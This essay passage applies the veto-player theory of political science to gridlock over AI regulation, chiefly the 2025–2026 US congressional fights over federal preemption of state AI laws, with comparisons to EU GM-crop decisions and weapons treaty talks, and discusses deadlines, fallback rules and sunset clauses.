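Disagreement held up decisions for years in only two of the eight cases, the weapons talks and the growing of GM crops, and in both the objectors were governments with votes. Publishing dissent doesn't seem to have caused the delays. The NRC must give staff who dissent a reasoned answer, but Diablo Canyon kept running while Peck waited for his. In the weapons talks, a government can block a text without giving reasons. Eight cases this varied can't prove a rule, but political scientists have a theory that predicts this pattern.

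### Veto players on a scale from 0 to 10

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares political systems by their capacity to change policy, which depends on their veto players, the actors who must agree to a change. It distinguishes institutional veto players, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a governing coalition. A body such as a parliament counts as one veto player and usually decides by majority vote. Policy change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart.

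Suppose AI policies are placed on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a ban on all advanced models). Three actors prefer 3, 5 and 9. Each supports a proposal only if it is closer to their preference than the current policy is.

If current policy is at 4, the actor at 3 will accept only a new policy between 2 and 4, the actor at 5 only one between 4 and 6, and the actor at 9 any that is stricter than 4. No proposal satisfies all three, so a unanimity rule blocks every change. Under majority rule, the actors at 5 and 9 can move policy to 5. It then stays there, because two of the three will oppose any further move.

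If current policy is at 1, the actor at 3 accepts anything between 1 and 5. The other two accept that range too, as well as stricter rules. Because the current policy is now bad for all three, they can agree on 3, even though they disagree with one another as much as before.

| Current policy | Veto players' preferences | What all of them accept | What a majority could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 5, 9 | Nothing | Move to 5 |
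| 1 | 3, 5, 9 | Anything between 1 and 5 | Move to 5 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 9 | Nothing | Move to 3 |

Suppose an adviser who prefers 1 publishes a fierce dissent but has no vote. The results for the original three actors stay the same. If she becomes a fourth veto player while current policy is at 1, she blocks the move to 3 because she already has the policy she wants. Three of the four actors would prefer 3 to 1, so this is gridlock as defined earlier.

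A fourth veto player at 6 would have changed nothing, because that actor accepts everything the first three can agree on. Adding a veto player therefore matters only if that actor would reject a change the others would all accept. The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. With current policy at 1 and the original three actors, the actor at 9 could propose 4.9, and the other two would still prefer it to no change.

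Tsebelis (2002) says in *Veto Players* that he does not aim to show which institutions are better, and the model can't show this either. If the objector at 1 is right that regulation would do more harm than good, her veto prevents a mistake.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that preferences are fixed, that everyone knows what each option will do, and that the whole dispute can be placed on a single scale. It also assumes that people without votes have no influence, which is the least realistic of these assumptions for advisory bodies.

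Suppose current policy is at 4 and a well-argued minority report convinces the actor at 3 that AI is more dangerous than they thought. Their preference rises to 4.5, so they will now accept anything between 4 and 5. All three actors can then agree on 4.5, and a dissenter without a vote has unblocked the decision. But if current policy is at 1 and a dissent shifts the same actor's preference from 3 to 1, that actor will veto every change.

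Advisers can also delay a decision. If the law requires a report before a vote, an adviser can block the vote temporarily by not finishing the report. People who manufacture doubt can cause a similar delay without any formal power by persuading voters to wait for more evidence.

The default outcome may also change. A testing rule that counts as 4 when a company releases one AI model a year might protect people no better than a 1 when it releases one every month. In the three-actor model, this drop could end a deadlock, since every actor accepts change once policy falls to 1. But they would agree only after the protection had weakened, so this would be little help to anyone facing the evidence dilemma.

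Real disputes usually involve several issues, which lets people trade. A legislator who dislikes safety audits may accept them in return for a single national rule. Such deals can break a deadlock, but they can also create one if neither side will vote for the other's half alone. With several issues, one majority may also prefer policy A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so majority rule may have no stable winner.

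### Five conditions for gridlock

Five conditions seem likely to turn disagreement into gridlock. The weapons talks and the two kinds of GM decision offer a rough test of them.

| Condition | Weapons treaty | Growing GM crops | Importing GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenters hold vetoes | Yes, each country does | Only as a group, and the Commission can still authorise | Only as a group, and the Commission can still authorise |
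| The default outcome suits one side | Yes, those content with existing law | Yes, opponents | Yes, opponents |
| There is no deadline | No; the first was in 2026 and the next is in 2028 | Yes, in practice | No; the Commission says it must decide |
| No other forum can act | No; willing states could negotiate elsewhere | Largely; states can ban a crop but not authorise it | Largely |
| Objections can return without new evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
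| What happened | Gridlock | A stall, though most states voting on 1507 maize preferred it | Authorisation |

A veto matters most when its holder is content with the default outcome. Russia and Israel think existing law is sufficient, so they lose little if negotiations fail. A country that disliked both the draft treaty and the existing law would have a reason to compromise. The first two conditions therefore matter in combination, and in the model they are enough to produce gridlock.

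The other three conditions are less reliable. A deadline puts pressure on objectors only if they dislike the result of missing it. The weapons talks had a deadline, and governments met it by deleting requirements that Russia, the United States and others opposed, then gave themselves two more years. Missing the deadline would have left existing law in place, which some of the objectors wanted anyway.

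Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, but probably without the countries best able to build the weapons. Moving to another forum helps only if the people whose behaviour matters will accept its decisions.

Repeated objections are not enough to cause gridlock. The European Parliament has passed dozens of non-binding objections to GM crops, and the Commission has still authorised imports.

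GM cultivation is the most awkward case because it meets most of the conditions and has stalled for years, yet the vote on growing 1507 maize suggests that it isn't gridlock. The five conditions seem to predict that policy will stay the same, but they can't show whether a majority wanted it to change. Finding that out requires asking decision-makers which of the available options they would choose, preferably in a recorded vote.

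### The 99 to 1 vote

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and states have written many of their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a technology trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Companies complain that state rules form a patchwork and want Congress to override them, which is known as federal preemption.

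In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. This route was attractive because a budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The Senate's version was milder than the word "moratorium" suggests, since it would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025).

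Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that the proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws would undermine laws on children's safety and privacy. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, she and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. After the deal collapsed, Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

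Senators agreed less than their 99-1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws suggests. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill* reports that Cruz himself voted to remove it. Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle. In a statement quoted in Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025), she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the result would let senators work together on a new federal framework.

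Some of the 99 senators who voted to strip the moratorium may have cared more about saving the wider budget bill than about AI. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) explains that a handful of Republican dissenters were enough to defeat the moratorium, because the party's majority was slim and Democrats were united against it. The Senate then passed the budget bill by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, so one more Republican vote against the bill would have defeated it.

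The vote therefore settled only whether to keep the moratorium in that bill. A senator who wanted no preemption, one who wanted it with better protections and one who had lost the argument all voted the same way. The drafters of the next bill would have learned much more from a short signed explanation by each senator.

### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption soon tried again, hoping to add it to the annual defence bill. But on 2 December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He said Republicans were still looking elsewhere.

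Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. It also directed officials to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

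The White House published its recommendations to Congress on AI legislation on 20 March 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes them as non-binding in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. House Republican leaders endorsed the plan, but AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) called passage a "heavy lift" because it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, complained that the plan did not hold AI companies accountable.

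On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more promising compromise in a 269-page draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but let them regulate its use. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

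The plan traded one issue against another, and people worried about AI's dangers criticized it. A safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze on state laws and warned that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

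The authors then divided the draft, which might otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. By 17 September none had reached the House floor. The main safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

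In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress starts in January 2027. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the start of December.

Her main change is "floor preemption", under which a federal rule would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Suppose one state's rules are at 7 on the earlier scale, another state has none, and the federal rule is at 5. Ordinary preemption would put both states at 5. With a floor, the first state would stay at 7 and the second would rise to 5.

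A company that wanted one moderate national rule would still face two rules and a stricter total burden than before, so it might prefer no federal law. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who that would be as one of the open questions. A yearly audit and a duty to report incidents within a day protect people in different ways, so neither is obviously more protective.

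The election changed two veto players, the House and the Senate, but the president and a Senate minority can still block a bill. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. His executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a floor that preserves the strictest state laws would not be one.

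### Gridlock or a choice not to regulate

A law may stay the same because legislators could not agree on a change or because they agreed to leave it alone. In July 2025, the Senate considered a proposal to restrict state regulation of AI and rejected it, so states remained free to regulate because of a decision, not gridlock.

The White House has also chosen to seek few federal rules on AI, citing mainly competition with other countries and the cost of complying with 50 sets of laws. Critics can dispute those reasons, but calling the result gridlock would wrongly suggest that the president tried to regulate and failed.

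The lack of a federal safety law is harder to classify. According to Saxena, Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo said that disclosure and third-party audits were already drawing support from both large AI developers and safety advocates. If most legislators also support those measures, they may be stuck in gridlock because neither side accepts the other's terms on preemption. But Congress has not voted on the measures alone, so nobody knows whether a majority supports them.

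Privacy law has a precedent for such a blockage, and there too states have acted without a federal statute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that disagreement over preemption doomed recent efforts in Congress. Legislators could agree that people should control their data and still fail to pass a bill because they disagreed about whether California may set stronger protections.

Congress can pass laws on AI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill. The version enacted in December 2025 has a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies. An attempt to add preemption to that bill failed the same month, which suggests that the obstacle is the dispute over preemption more than AI in general.

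The five conditions only partly fit the preemption debate in Congress. There are many vetoes and no deadline for Congress to pass a law, but the default outcome is changing because states keep passing laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Supporters of strong state laws can therefore wait longer than the industry can. Those who want to change the default keep reintroducing preemption, whereas in the weapons talks it is mainly the defenders of existing law who can reopen agreed text.

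Above all, other forums can act when Congress is deadlocked. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 despite industry opposition. Federal officials can also influence the states without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, a Republican's safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The lawsuits and the letter may not have been decisive.

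Congress could vote separately on the federal safety duties and on preemption before voting on a package. The first two votes could be advisory, so that members who accept one part only in exchange for the other would not risk getting one without the other. Each side could also publish a page of reasons. If Congress then passed nothing, voters could see whether it had rejected the safety rules or had supported them but failed to agree on preemption.

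### What deadlines and fallbacks cost

A deadline saves time mainly by limiting how long people can object, so it most disadvantages people who need time to organise. A recent example is a US energy bill that would speed up permits for construction projects. Tribal and environmental groups opposed it from the time senators unveiled it in September 2026, because they thought it removed too many environmental protections and duties to consult Tribes.

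In *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, Neenan (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee advanced the bill by 8 votes to 5 on 30 November and voted down each Democratic amendment. Republican leaders would soon lose their majority, so they had good reason to hurry. Jim McGovern, the committee's top Democrat, complained that the House had skipped its usual hearings and was offering members a "take it or leave it" choice. The Senate's long negotiations over the bill partly answer his complaint, but they do not replace a hearing for Tribes that the negotiators left unsatisfied.

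A fallback decision, which takes effect automatically if there is no agreement by the deadline, puts more pressure on objectors. It also largely determines who wins. If the three actors at 3, 5 and 9 must decide unanimously and the fallback is 1, they can agree on anything between 1 and 5, which suits the actor at 3. If the fallback is 10, the actor at 9 will accept only something between 8 and 10. The other two prefer anything in that range to 10, so the actor at 3 may end up voting for 8.1.

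Whoever writes the fallback, the rule that applies when no decision is reached, has much of the power that a veto would give. In the EU, the Commission's power to authorise imports after a deadlock favours companies, while automatic refusal, which Parliament prefers, would favour opponents. A temporary and reversible measure might be fairer. For a disputed AI model, a regulator could allow limited release with close monitoring for six months. People who fear an immediate catastrophe would reasonably object that some releases can't be reversed.

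### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date lets people accept a law that they would not accept permanently. In the June 2026 draft, the audit duties and the freeze on state laws would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Obernolte and Trahan could offer something to both sides and let a later Congress judge the result with better evidence.

Expiry dates favour people who preferred the earlier policy. Suppose a law moves policy from position 1 to position 5 for three years, and by the end of that time one of the veto players prefers position 1. That player can restore the old policy by refusing to renew the law. Without an expiry date, the same player would have needed all the other veto players to agree to repeal it. Any group that relies on the law's protection must therefore win support for it again when it expires.

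A three-year freeze can also be too long for those who lose power while it lasts. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill failed, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith describes the freeze as part of the FRONTIER Act, while Saxena places it in the June draft. Either way, Fiefia's point is that a state would have to wait for the freeze to expire before it could respond to a new danger in how companies build AI.

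Congress could let the freeze expire after 18 months, because it stops other elected bodies from acting, and keep the audits in force until Congress repealed them. The industry would get less from that bargain and might refuse it. But the states would not have to trust a future Congress to give their powers back, and a single veto player could not end the audits just by waiting.

A scheduled review is gentler, because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. This protects people who depend on the law. But it gives opponents little leverage, since the majority can hold the review and change nothing. Officials may also neglect the review, as the UK government apparently did with its rules for the International AI Safety Report.

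A review is more useful to a minority if the law names the reviewers, sets a date and requires a published answer to each signed dissent. The minority could also state at the start what evidence would show that it had been right. If its members expect audits to miss a certain kind of failure, for example, the reviewers would have to look for that failure and report what they found. The majority would have to explain its decision if the reviewers found the failure and it still kept the law unchanged.
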